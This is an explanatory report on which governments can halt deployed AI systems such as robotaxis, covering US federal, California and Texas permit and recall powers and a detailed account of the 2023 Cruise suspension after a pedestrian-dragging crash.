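# Who Can Halt a Deployed AI System When Governments Disagree: Lessons from Driverless Cars

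## What it means to halt a deployed AI system

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways in November 2026, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV can make such an order take effect the same day, but San Francisco cannot issue one, even though some of those freeways pass over its streets.

When a deployed AI system, meaning one already in public use, causes harm, a city, a state, a national government and a foreign regulator may each want to stop it, but often only one of them has the legal power to do so. A *halt* is any official order that stops all or part of a deployed system's operation, whatever its legal form. Governments have halted driverless taxis more often than any other AI system, so much of the practical evidence on how this power works comes from disputes over these cars.

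### The car, the driver and the fleet

An *automated driving system* is the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the driving task to include steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which some private cars offer, a human must supervise throughout. At Level 4, the system needs no human driver within its set conditions. Level 5 would work in all conditions, and nobody sells it yet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A *robotaxi* is a Level 4 taxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

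Those limits make up the system's *operational design domain*: the roads, places, speeds, hours and weather in which it is designed or permitted to drive. When a trip goes beyond the domain, or some part fails, the system should bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. Narrowing the domain is convenient for a regulator, which can ban freeways, night driving or driving in heavy rain while letting the rest of the service continue.

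The cars in a robotaxi fleet share their driving software, so they share its mistakes, whereas a state can deal with a human driver who misreads traffic cones by taking away one licence. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly its whole US fleet after at least 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Every recalled car had the fault, by the federal regulator's account in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), whether or not it had yet encountered a construction zone. Five months later Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, again over closed freeway lanes and also because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

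When a fleet's cars share software, one update can correct every car. But an order also has larger consequences, because a regulator's finding that the software is unsafe applies to the whole fleet, at least in the conditions where the fault appears.

### Who regulates what, and why the lines blur

American law developed on the assumption that a car has a separate human driver. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department of Washington, D.C., describes the traditional division of authority, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and their equipment, states license drivers, and local governments manage the roads.

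The main federal regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls. States register cars, make traffic laws and set insurance rules. Cities manage kerbs and lane closures, and employ many of the police officers and firefighters who respond to incidents on the street.

A robotaxi is both vehicle and driver. Suppose a car enters a lane that a road crew has closed. The state handles this as a traffic offence if a human was driving, and the federal government handles it as a vehicle defect if the brakes failed. If software was driving, it is both bad driving and defective equipment, so both governments can reasonably claim authority over it. Waymo's entries into freeway work zones led to federal recalls and a state restriction in the same year.

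In 2017 guidance, NHTSA strongly encouraged states to leave the safety design and performance of automated driving systems to the federal government alone. But the "performance" of such a system is its driving, which states have policed for as long as there have been driving licences. By February 2026, 43 states had still enacted laws on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress had not yet passed a law clarifying federal and state roles at that point, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*.

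Some of these state laws in effect license the company in place of the driver. California does this with a *deployment permit*, a state licence to run driverless vehicles for the public, which is separate from a testing permit. Under the Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act, a 2019 model law, a company instead declares itself the legal driver of its cars, and a state may suspend their registration if the company or the cars do not comply with the law. Buckley and colleagues found that states have adopted the act's provisions unevenly.

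Cities have ended up with the least control over robotaxis. City officials have "few—if any—tools" to guide operations, according to *Robotaxis Aren’t Coming, They’re Here* (2026), a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO).

### The forms a halt can take

Halts range from clearing one block during a fire to outlawing a whole kind of service. The state timings here are California's.

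| Form | What stops | Who typically orders it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency exclusion | Driverless cars in a marked area, for the length of an emergency | Local emergency officials | Minutes |
| Restriction | Part of a service, such as one road type, area or time of day | State permit regulator | Immediate for an imminent hazard, otherwise 30 days' notice |
| Suspension | All operation under a permit, until the regulator lifts the order | State permit regulator | As for a restriction |
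| Revocation | All operation, through withdrawal of the permit | State permit regulator | As for a restriction |
| Recall | Often nothing, while the manufacturer repairs the fault | The manufacturer, unprompted or under federal pressure | No fixed wait if unprompted; federal investigations generally take 4 to 18 months |
| Ban | A whole type of vehicle or service | A legislature | Usually months or years |
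| Voluntary pause (not an official order) | Whatever the operator chooses | The operator | As fast as the operator can act |

In California, an emergency exclusion is called *emergency geofencing*. An official sends the company a message that identifies an area by address, intersection or coordinates. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. None of its other cars may enter while the incident lasts. This is the only halt on the list that a local official can order without asking the state.

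Restriction, suspension and revocation all apply to the permit. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the ordinary procedure starts with 30 days' written notice, and the grounds include violating the permit rules and failing to answer the DMV's questions. The fast procedure requires a more serious ground, most importantly an *imminent hazard*, which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation of the risk can be completed. The DMV can then act immediately, and any hearing comes afterwards.

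The DMV can impose narrow restrictions, such as cutting the number of cars in one district, shortening operating hours, ruling out certain weather or requiring a human test driver in the vehicle. Even a revocation need not be permanent, because the DMV must lift it once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies.

A *recall* is a manufacturer's duty under US vehicle law to report and repair a safety defect. For software, the repair is usually an update, which the manufacturer can often send over the air. Waymo kept its robotaxi service running during its June 2026 recall, although headlines described the company as "pulling" the cars. A recall is the main federal remedy for a dangerous car and covers the whole country, but it may not take any cars off the road. It can still lead to a halt in California, where an open federal recall of an automated driving system is itself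 a ground under DMV rules for suspending the affected cars immediately.

Bans usually come from legislatures, and a law can ban a system without using the word "ban". Axios describes a New Jersey bill that would require every automated vehicle to have cameras and at least two other sensors, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. A place can also keep robotaxis out by never authorising them. In Washington, D.C., several companies were testing cars in 2026 while waiting for a law that would let them carry the public.

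An operator's own pause can cover more places than a regulator's order. After California's freeway order, Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market where it used them, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order applied only in California, so riders in Phoenix and Miami lost their freeway trips without any order from their own governments. A pause like this requires no hearing and no work from a regulator. But the company also decides when it ends, and unless some authority has imposed its own conditions, the company doesn't have to convince anyone else that the fault is fixed.

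### The right to stop a car and the means to stop it

Legal authority to halt a system is the right to order it to stop and to punish disobedience, while technical ability is the means to make it stop. Police usually have both over a human driver, since an officer with the right to stop a car can do so by raising a hand. The November recall involved Waymo cars that did not reliably stay stopped for police hand signals, so an officer could have full authority over a car and still fail to hold it in place.

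At higher levels, the authority to order a halt is separate by design from the ability to carry it out. The DMV can withdraw a company's permission to operate, but the company runs the controls. In emergency geofencing, an official marks the area and the company has to move the cars. These orders work because companies want to keep their permits and can normally communicate with their cars. If a company's network went down, it could not carry out even a lawful order.

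The remaining option is physical force. NACTO advises that in an emergency, the best way to move a vehicle that has no steering wheel or is hard to override may be to push it aside with a large vehicle. A fire crew can clear a single car this way, but the method is impractical for stopping a fleet of thousands.

### How the power to halt can fail

*Preemption* means that a higher government's law displaces a lower government's. In the United States, federal law can preempt state law, and state law can preempt local law. Where a federal vehicle safety standard is in force, any state standard for the same aspect of performance must be identical to it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Federal regulators have not yet set a standard for how well an automated driving system must drive, so the reach of this limit is open to argument.

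States override cities more directly. Florida and Texas forbid local regulation of robotaxis, according to NACTO, while California issues the permits itself, so its cities have none to suspend. Where state law is less settled, some cities are trying to write their own rules, including Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans, according to Axios. There is a reasonable case for preemption, since a company that operates in 15 metropolitan areas would struggle with 15 rulebooks. Buckley and colleagues report that states that preempt their cities do so to get one consistent approach. But preemption may leave the officials who see problems first unable to act on them.

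Preemption can contribute to *paralysis*, in which no authority halts a system that ought to stop, because each lacks the power, waits for another or faces a legal obstacle. This can happen even when each authority acts defensibly. For example, a city may want robotaxis off a dangerous road but have no power to order it, while the state prefers to wait for the federal investigation. If the investigation takes a year and ends in a recall, the cars keep running on that road in the meantime.

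*Regulatory capture* is a different failure, in which the authority has the power to halt a system but serves those with a stake in its decisions at the public's expense. The company that wants its cars on the road is the most obvious suspect, but others have a stake too. Uber is pushing for laws that would require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, Axios reports, and unions worried about drivers' jobs have defeated bills in many states. Such lobbying is ordinary politics and does not show that anyone has captured a regulator. But a regulator captured by Waymo would tend to leave dangerous cars running, while one captured by Waymo's competitors might stop safe cars.

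Any halting authority can make two mistakes. It can fail to stop a dangerous system (a *missed halt*) or stop one that was safe enough to run (a *false halt*). A false halt can cause injuries as well as lost revenue and longer waits for a ride. If robotaxis crash less often than people do, sending their passengers back to human drivers will injure some of them. In an industry comparison cited by the Congressional Research Service, robotaxis had 85% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over roughly 7 million miles. But a fair comparison is hard because robotaxis drive in selected areas. Each software update can also change how the cars perform, so a good record under last year's software is weaker evidence about this year's.

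A regulator facing a possible hazard therefore often cannot tell whether it is about to halt a safe system or leave a dangerous one running. California's test for an imminent hazard favours stopping, since it lets the DMV act before an investigation is complete, and some orders under such a test will turn out to be false halts. How governments share the power to halt matters as much as the test. If several governments can each halt a system alone, a real hazard is less likely to go unstopped, but more of them could stop a safe system by mistake or under pressure. If only one can, everyone depends on it being quick, well informed and honest. The question is which division of authority stops real hazards quickly without inviting capture or paralysis.

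## Finding which office can order a halt

One way to find out who can stop a robotaxi fleet in an American city is to check what permission the company needed before its first trip. An office that granted permission can usually revoke it, but any other office needs some other legal authority over the company and often has none.

The search therefore starts in the state's vehicle code, regardless of which city is complaining. The code may name an agency that authorises driverless operation. A second agency may license companies to carry paying passengers, which gives the state another permission to withdraw. States also tend to remove local power in the same code, in a clause about "political subdivisions", the legal term for cities and counties. A reader can check federal law last because it is the same in every city, though much depends on whether the vehicle is a car or a truck.

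For a fleet in San Francisco or Austin, the search produces these answers.

| Authority | What it can stop | Legal trigger | Notice required | Time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA (federal) | Nothing directly; it can order a recall | A safety defect, or breach of a federal vehicle standard | An initial decision, then a chance for the manufacturer to respond | Investigations generally take 4 to 18 months |
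| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | A truck, its driver or a carrier's operations, but generally not a robotaxi | A safety violation that creates an imminent hazard | None; review follows within 10 days | Immediate |
| California DMV | All or part of a company's driverless operation | An imminent hazard, or a breach of the permit rules | None for an imminent hazard, otherwise written notice in advance | Immediate, or after the notice period |
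| California Public Utilities Commission | The paid passenger service | A breach of its own permit or orders | Set by utilities law, separately from the DMV's rules | When the commission's order provides |
| Texas DMV, for danger | All or part of a company's driverless operation | An unsafe vehicle that has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to | Notice of intent, with a "reasonable period" to fix the fault | After that period, then up to 20 more days |
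| Texas DMV, for paperwork | A company's whole authorisation | Missing or outdated documents | None | When the department sends an email |
| City of San Francisco | Driverless cars inside a marked emergency area | An emergency | None | Two minutes |
| City of Austin | No fleet; its police can enforce traffic law against a car | A traffic violation | None | At the roadside |

### NHTSA can order a repair

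NHTSA can act against a dangerous fleet in any state, but mainly through its power over defects, and a defect case moves in stages.

The agency usually opens with a *preliminary evaluation*, in which investigators gather complaints and crash reports and ask the manufacturer for data. If the problem looks real, they upgrade the case to an *engineering analysis* and use inspections and tests to find the cause and judge the risk. They can close the case at either stage. Manufacturers often announce a recall before the case advances, because federal law already requires a company to report a defect once it learns of it and decides in good faith that it affects safety.

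If the manufacturer refuses to act voluntarily, NHTSA has to follow the formal procedure in the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. The agency makes an initial decision that a defect exists, immediately notifies the manufacturer, gives it the information behind the decision and publishes a notice. The manufacturer can then argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. "Any interested person", which would include a city, may also present evidence and arguments. Only then can NHTSA make a final decision. If it finds a defect, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the fault. The notices must go out "within a reasonable time", which the U.S. Code leaves the agency to define.

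The manufacturer can still contest the order in court. If it does, NHTSA may order it, under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, to send owners a provisional notice that the government has found a defect and the company disputes the finding. A lawsuit can therefore leave the public with a warning but no repair, even after the agency has decided.

This procedure doesn't let NHTSA order cars off the road while it investigates, and the order it can issue at the end requires the manufacturer to notify owners and repair the cars. If the manufacturer refused, the government would have to ask a federal court to enforce the order. The procedure suits a fault in a million family cars, whose owners need to hear about it and book a repair. It suits robotaxis less well, because a company that owns its whole fleet has no other owners to notify and could stop every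 car that evening if an office had the power to order it.

NHTSA can apply pressure without a formal order. In July 2026 it objected that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and it gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*). Setting a deadline like this is much faster than a defect investigation, and companies have good reason to cooperate with an agency that can open one, but it does not take any cars off the street.

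Federal law treats trucks differently. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates interstate truck and bus companies. When a safety violation creates an imminent hazard, the agency can order a vehicle or driver out of service, or order the company to stop all or part of its operations. The order takes effect at once, and the company gets a review within ten days.

The difference arises because NHTSA regulates the company that built the vehicle, which has usually sold it and no longer controls it, while FMCSA regulates the company that operates the vehicle and can take it off the road. A robotaxi company also operates its vehicles, but FMCSA's authority generally covers heavy vehicles and buses, so a taxi carrying two people across town falls outside it. Robotaxi fleets are therefore subject to the slower of the two federal procedures, even though their operators could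 comply with the faster one.

### California's two permissions

A robotaxi service in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV permits the driving, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates hired passenger transport as well as utilities, permits the paid passenger service.

A DMV suspension stops more than a CPUC suspension does. A company may charge passengers for driverless rides only if it holds a DMV deployment permit, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. If the DMV suspends that permit, both the cars and the paid rides stop, regardless of the CPUC's position. If the CPUC suspends its own approval, the paid rides stop but the DMV permit stays in force. The company could keep running the cars without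 paying passengers, or use them to deliver groceries, since delivery needs a DMV permit and is not a passenger service. Concerns about how the cars drive should therefore go to the DMV, while complaints about how a company treats its riders are better sent to the CPUC.

The agencies can also move in opposite directions while each acts within its own powers. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local body, asked the CPUC to refuse Waymo's request to offer commercial service throughout the city, which the authority had no power to block itself. It cited emergency calls about stalled cars and erratic driving. That August the CPUC approved round-the-clock commercial service for Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. Within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV, another state agency,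 asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

The DMV negotiated that cut because its rules then offered only suspension or revocation. Its 2026 rules added the power to impose narrower restrictions. They also let the DMV act on other agencies' findings, for example when the US Department of Transportation has put a vehicle on its list of out-of-service orders, or when the Federal Transit Administration, which oversees public transport, has issued a directive or restriction. Since April 2026 California has allowed driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, so a manufacturer could now lose a state permit because of a federal order against one of its trucks.

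By June 2026 the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, by the California Assembly's count. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV quickly took away the company's permit. Federal investigators found that the driving software had shut off less than three seconds before the crash, because it could mistake a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location. NHTSA's recall covered three vehicles, and the agency accepted the company's corrected code without requiring the cars to be permanently removed from the road. California restored the permit by late 2022, on condition that a safety driver ride in the car. The state thus imposed a halt of about a year over a crash that the federal government handled with a software repair.

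In California, a city police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a *notice of noncompliance* to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as involving a clear danger of injury. The notice does not stop the fleet, but it gets the officer's observation to the only office that can do so immediately.

### Texas's slow suspension

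For most of the past decade, Texas had no permit for robotaxis. A 2017 law let driverless vehicles operate if they complied with certain federal laws, were registered and titled in Texas, and carried data recorders, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a related proposal.

The legislature changed that in 2025 by passing Senate Bill 2807, which requires a company to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The authorisation costs nothing and never expires.

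The Texas authorization is also easy to obtain. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the applicant states in writing that its vehicles carry a recording device, comply with federal standards, have registration and insurance, and can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. It also certifies that it has given the state a plan for how emergency crews should handle the cars. The department must approve any complete application. California, by comparison, requires a company to drive an ordinary-sized vehicle for 50,000 test miles with a human aboard before getting a driverless permit.

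Taking the authorisation away for safety reasons is much harder. Texas DMV must first determine that a vehicle is "not in safe operational condition" and that its operation endangers the public, meaning that it has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department then sends the company a notice of intent, which summarises the evidence and gives a reasonable period to correct the problem. The case ends if the company corrects the problem and certifies how it did so. Otherwise, the department issues a decision to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorisation. The company has ten days to request a review, and the department has ten more to answer. The decision takes effect only when the review ends or, if the company doesn't request one, on the eleventh day.

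*Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reports that California's freeway order against Waymo followed two traffic incidents. If the incidents had happened in Houston, Texas DMV might have sent a notice of intent on 1 March, giving Waymo two weeks to fix the fault. If Waymo did not fix it, the department could issue a decision on 15 March. Waymo could ask for a review on 25 March, and the department could take until 4 April to answer. The cars could lawfully use the freeways throughout those five weeks. This example assumes that the incidents met the standard of serious bodily injury.

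Once an order is in force, the company can ask for a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings, an independent body that hears disputes with agencies. The hearing must take place within 60 days of the department's final determination. If it does not, the authorisation is restored automatically. A fleet could therefore return to the road because the hearing calendar was full, without anyone deciding that it was safe. The department must also lift the order promptly whenever the company corrects the fault and certifies the correction. The act does not require an outside test of the repair.

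Texas DMV can suspend a company's authorisation immediately if the company fails to update its documents within 30 days of a material change or ignores a request for current ones. Under Texas DMV's *Adjudicative Practice and Procedure* (2025), the rules that carry out the act, the suspension takes effect when the department emails the notice. A company whose cars are likely to seriously injure someone, however, first gets notice and time to respond. The difference makes some sense, because a missing form is easy to confirm and fix, whereas a mistaken finding of danger could shut down a safe service. But California faces the same risk and handles it by issuing the order first and holding the hearing afterwards.

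While the department was writing its rules, the city of Austin proposed a process for immediately stopping a company's operations in urgent circumstances. The department declined, saying it could already suspend an authorisation immediately over problems with documents. It had little room to agree, because under the act it can suspend or restrict an authorisation only through the document procedure or the slower safety procedure. Dallas asked for clear triggers, such as repeated incidents, and the department replied that it was too early to define any without experience of enforcement.

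Texas cities cannot order a halt themselves, because the act bars them from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" related to the operation of automated vehicles. Local police still enforce traffic law, and any citation goes to the company holding the authorisation. When Austin asked whether cities could be parties to a suspension case, the department answered that the legislature had given the job to the department, not to cities. The department's decision-maker may consider local views but does not have to. A Texas city therefore has a clearer right to present its case in a federal defect proceeding than in a state suspension case.

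The serious bodily injury standard also excludes much of what cities complain about. Texas DMV tells the public that it is unlikely to act on complaints that do not meet this standard. Cars that stall in bus lanes every evening would probably not meet it, but cars that block ambulances might, if the department accepted that the delays were likely to cause serious injury.

Under the same act, a company that sells driverless rides through an app also needs a permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, because it counts as a *transportation network company*, the legal category for firms like Uber. This resembles California's split between driving and paid service, and the agency's rules may provide another way to halt a Texas fleet.

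### States with no permit to suspend

Before May 2026, Texas did not require robotaxi companies to hold a state authorisation, so an official who thought a fleet was dangerous had none to suspend. Police could ticket individual cars, NHTSA could investigate, and the legislature could change the law, though it meets in regular session only every other year. In any state that doesn't require a permit, officials have to rely on powers that lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

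The 2019 model act relies on the power to suspend a vehicle's registration. Some states also give the governor a reserve power. In Ohio, companies register with DriveOhio, a state office, and may test on any public road. According to Buckley and colleagues, who describe the rules as of October 2024, the governor may pause the testing of any vehicle on evidence that it is not working properly. That could be quicker than anything in Texas law, but it leaves the decision to an elected politician, who may want the industry's jobs or face voters angry about a crash.

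Pennsylvania requires authorisation for testing, and its transport department can suspend a company whose vehicles use the same driving software as any vehicle involved in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. As written, this would cover a crash in another state. The test in the Texas act is instead whether "an automated motor vehicle" is in safe condition, and the act refers to the authorisation "for the vehicle". Texas DMV could reasonably argue that a software fault found in one car makes every car with the same software unsafe. But a company with thousands of cars and one crash could argue otherwise, which Pennsylvania's wording prevents.

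Arizona, where Waymo has long run driverless taxis, takes a fairly hands-off approach to regulation, as does Texas, according to Buckley and colleagues. When they interviewed state agencies in 2024, the DMV answered for California, while the Arizona Commerce Authority, an economic development agency, answered for Arizona.

Their survey has a table of state laws from about June 2023. Of the 35 states listed, ten allowed only testing, and 17 had overridden local authority over automated vehicles. The table is useful for a first look, but it predates the Texas authorisation, and the survey describes a draft of the California rules that the DMV completed in April 2026. For any particular city, the current state code is the source to rely on.

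How quickly an official can halt a system depends more on whether the law lets them act before the facts are settled than on whether the system needs a permit. California law and federal trucking law both allow such early action. Texas now requires a permit but would need weeks to suspend it over a danger to life, while Ohio's governor could pause a test programme even though the state had no permit requirement.

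The permit systems have another limit, though it hardly matters yet. Texas requires authorisation only for commercial operation, so someone who uses their own driverless car privately needs none. If carmakers begin selling such cars to families, there will be no authorisation for Texas to suspend when the software proves dangerous, and the main remedy will again be a federal recall.

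## Getting the facts in time: the Cruise suspension of 2023

In October 2023 the California DMV had the power to suspend a driverless fleet immediately, but it took 22 days to suspend Cruise's after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. For half of that time the DMV did not have a copy of the full video, although Cruise had one by the morning after the incident.

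A regulator can act only on what it knows, and a robotaxi's operator holds most of the evidence. Police can question the driver after an ordinary crash, while investigators of a robotaxi crash need the company's camera footage and software logs to learn what the car detected and why it moved. A bystander may see one car do something dangerous, but only the company can readily tell whether the rest of the fleet would do the same.

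### The city's evidence and the August vote

In December 2022 Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to charge for rides without a safety driver throughout San Francisco at all hours. At the time it could do so only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

San Francisco's transport agencies and its Mayor's Office of Disability objected. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), the city had used 911 calls to count 92 unplanned stops between 29 May and 31 December 2022, the large majority of them by Cruise cars. Cruise cars had also obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. The city asked the CPUC to keep the service out of downtown and peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in set steps.

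The city was counting 911 calls because no rule required companies to report such stops. Companies sent the CPUC some operating data but claimed confidentiality, so the city saw only redacted versions. From public data, the city calculated that Cruise's rate of injury collisions was much higher than that of human drivers. The analysis covered six months and about 790,000 miles, and the CPUC rejected it as lacking rigour. The CPUC was concerned about the stops and about cars blocking fire crews, but it called the city's reports "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its decision.

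The CPUC had a point, since six months of driving is weak evidence for an injury rate, but its own evidence was also weak. The commission relied on Cruise's report of five collisions under its permit, none with injuries, while conceding that its own reporting rules might not reveal safety problems as they emerged. The lack of data counted against the city, which had no way to obtain it. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC approved round-the-clock paid service throughout San Francisco, with no limit on fleet size, and left better data collection to a later rulemaking.

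Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. Cruise then agreed to run only half its fleet.

### The crash and the morning after

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023).

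The second movement was a safety manoeuvre. Cruise's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and, as programmed, tried to pull out of traffic and reach a minimal risk condition. The human driver caused the first collision, which mattered for assigning blame. The second movement mattered more to a regulator deciding whether to halt the fleet, because other Cruise cars with the same software could repeat it.

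The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reconstructed the company's response in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, using more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former staff and contractors. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the pedestrian beneath it. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but staff did not receive a link until 6:28. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that morning.

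Early that afternoon Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they could fix the software. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this and kept the cars on the road. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an engineering term for a very rare situation. Cruise's executives thus made the first decision about a halt, and they had better evidence than any regulator.

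### What each agency saw

Cruise planned to play the full video at each briefing and wait for questions. Its staff did not intend to point out the dragging.

NHTSA's online meeting began at 10:30 a.m. The presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video. According to at least two participants, he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the "biggest issue", yet nobody raised it with NHTSA. Cruise sent the agency the complete file at 1:40 p.m.

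About an hour later Cruise filed its written crash report, which left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging. The company's ten-day update also left it out. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on 3 November, after General Motors, its parent company, pressed for a fuller account.

Cruise briefed the DMV and the California Highway Patrol at 11:30 a.m. on 3 October. According to the DMV, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention any further movement. Cruise disputes this.

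A Cruise representative telephoned the CPUC, whose analyst later swore that he had described only an immediate stop, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. The representative recalled offering to show her the video, but she said he had not. On 5 October the CPUC requested the footage in writing and gave Cruise 14 days to respond. Cruise took all 14 days.

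San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials met Cruise at 3:30 p.m. on 3 October. This time the video played properly, as many as half a dozen times. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. City officials understood the crash within a day, but they had no power to halt the fleet. Two of the Cruise employees present were also seeing the full video for the first time, and they were startled when the car moved again. This makes it less likely that state officials saw a clear copy that morning and missed the ending.

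The dragging became public three days later, on 6 October, when *Forbes* published an allegation from Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Cruise had been telling journalists that the car stopped immediately after the impact, and it kept saying this on 3 October after its communications team knew otherwise.

The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for complete footage by the next day. Cruise waited until 13 October and then showed officials a nine-minute compilation that omitted the camera angles showing the movement most clearly. The officials insisted on the original footage, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

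| Authority | When it saw or received the full video | Days after crash | Action | Days after crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco agencies | 3 October | 1 | None; they had no power to halt the fleet | – |
| NHTSA | 3 October | 1 | Opened an investigation on 16 October | 14 |
| California DMV | 13 October; Cruise says it also played the video on 3 October | 11 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October | 22 |
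| CPUC | 19 October | 17 | Its permission lapsed with the DMV's on 24 October; it opened its own case on 1 December | 22 and 60 |

If NHTSA had forwarded the file on the afternoon it arrived, the DMV would have had it ten days sooner. But missing evidence explains only part of the delay. The DMV's request of 10 October suggests that it knew or suspected by then that the car had moved again, yet it issued its order 11 days after receiving the video. Cruise's driverless cars could lawfully operate throughout. An accusation of misrepresentation deserves careful checking, but the DMV could have suspended the permit on safety grounds without first establishing what Cruise had shown it.

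### The suspension and the disputed video

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit, effective immediately. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In a separate order, it suspended the company's driverless testing permit. CBS News reported that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, welcomed the decision in his office's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) and renewed the city's call for the CPUC to reverse the August expansion. The city could not reverse the expansion itself, even after the DMV had accepted that the cars were unsafe.

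Cruise denied withholding anything. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company had shown DMV officials the full video several times on 3 October, and the DMV replied that it stood by its order. On its blog, Cruise wrote that it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. The CPUC called that claim misleading because the commission had waited more than two weeks for its copy.

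Quinn Emanuel could not establish exactly what the DMV saw. Several Cruise participants remembered playing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV that the company had not played it all. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. The firm concluded that Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full version, but that connection problems may well have kept the DMV from seeing the ending. It also concluded that Cruise should have described the dragging aloud in any case, and that the evidence did not establish that the company intended to mislead regulators.

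That last finding warrants caution because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) noted in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but wrote nothing about General Motors' own. Still, the firm published evidence that hurt its client, including second-hand accounts of an employee's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

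The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California later charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation (Claims Journal, 2024). The charge is hard to reconcile with an account in which poor judgement and a bad internet connection explain everything. However, it concerned what Cruise gave NHTSA, so it does not settle what the DMV saw on 3 October.

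### The penalties and the end of Cruise

Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. In a January 2024 ruling, the CPUC asked why the company should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had failed to give the full details. Cruise raised its offer to that amount a few months before the commission approved the settlement in June 2024 (Claims Journal, 2024). The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024).

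NHTSA's penalty was larger. Under its *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports and to report regularly, for at least two years, on its operations, software updates and known traffic violations. The criminal case ended in November with a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company meets agreed conditions.

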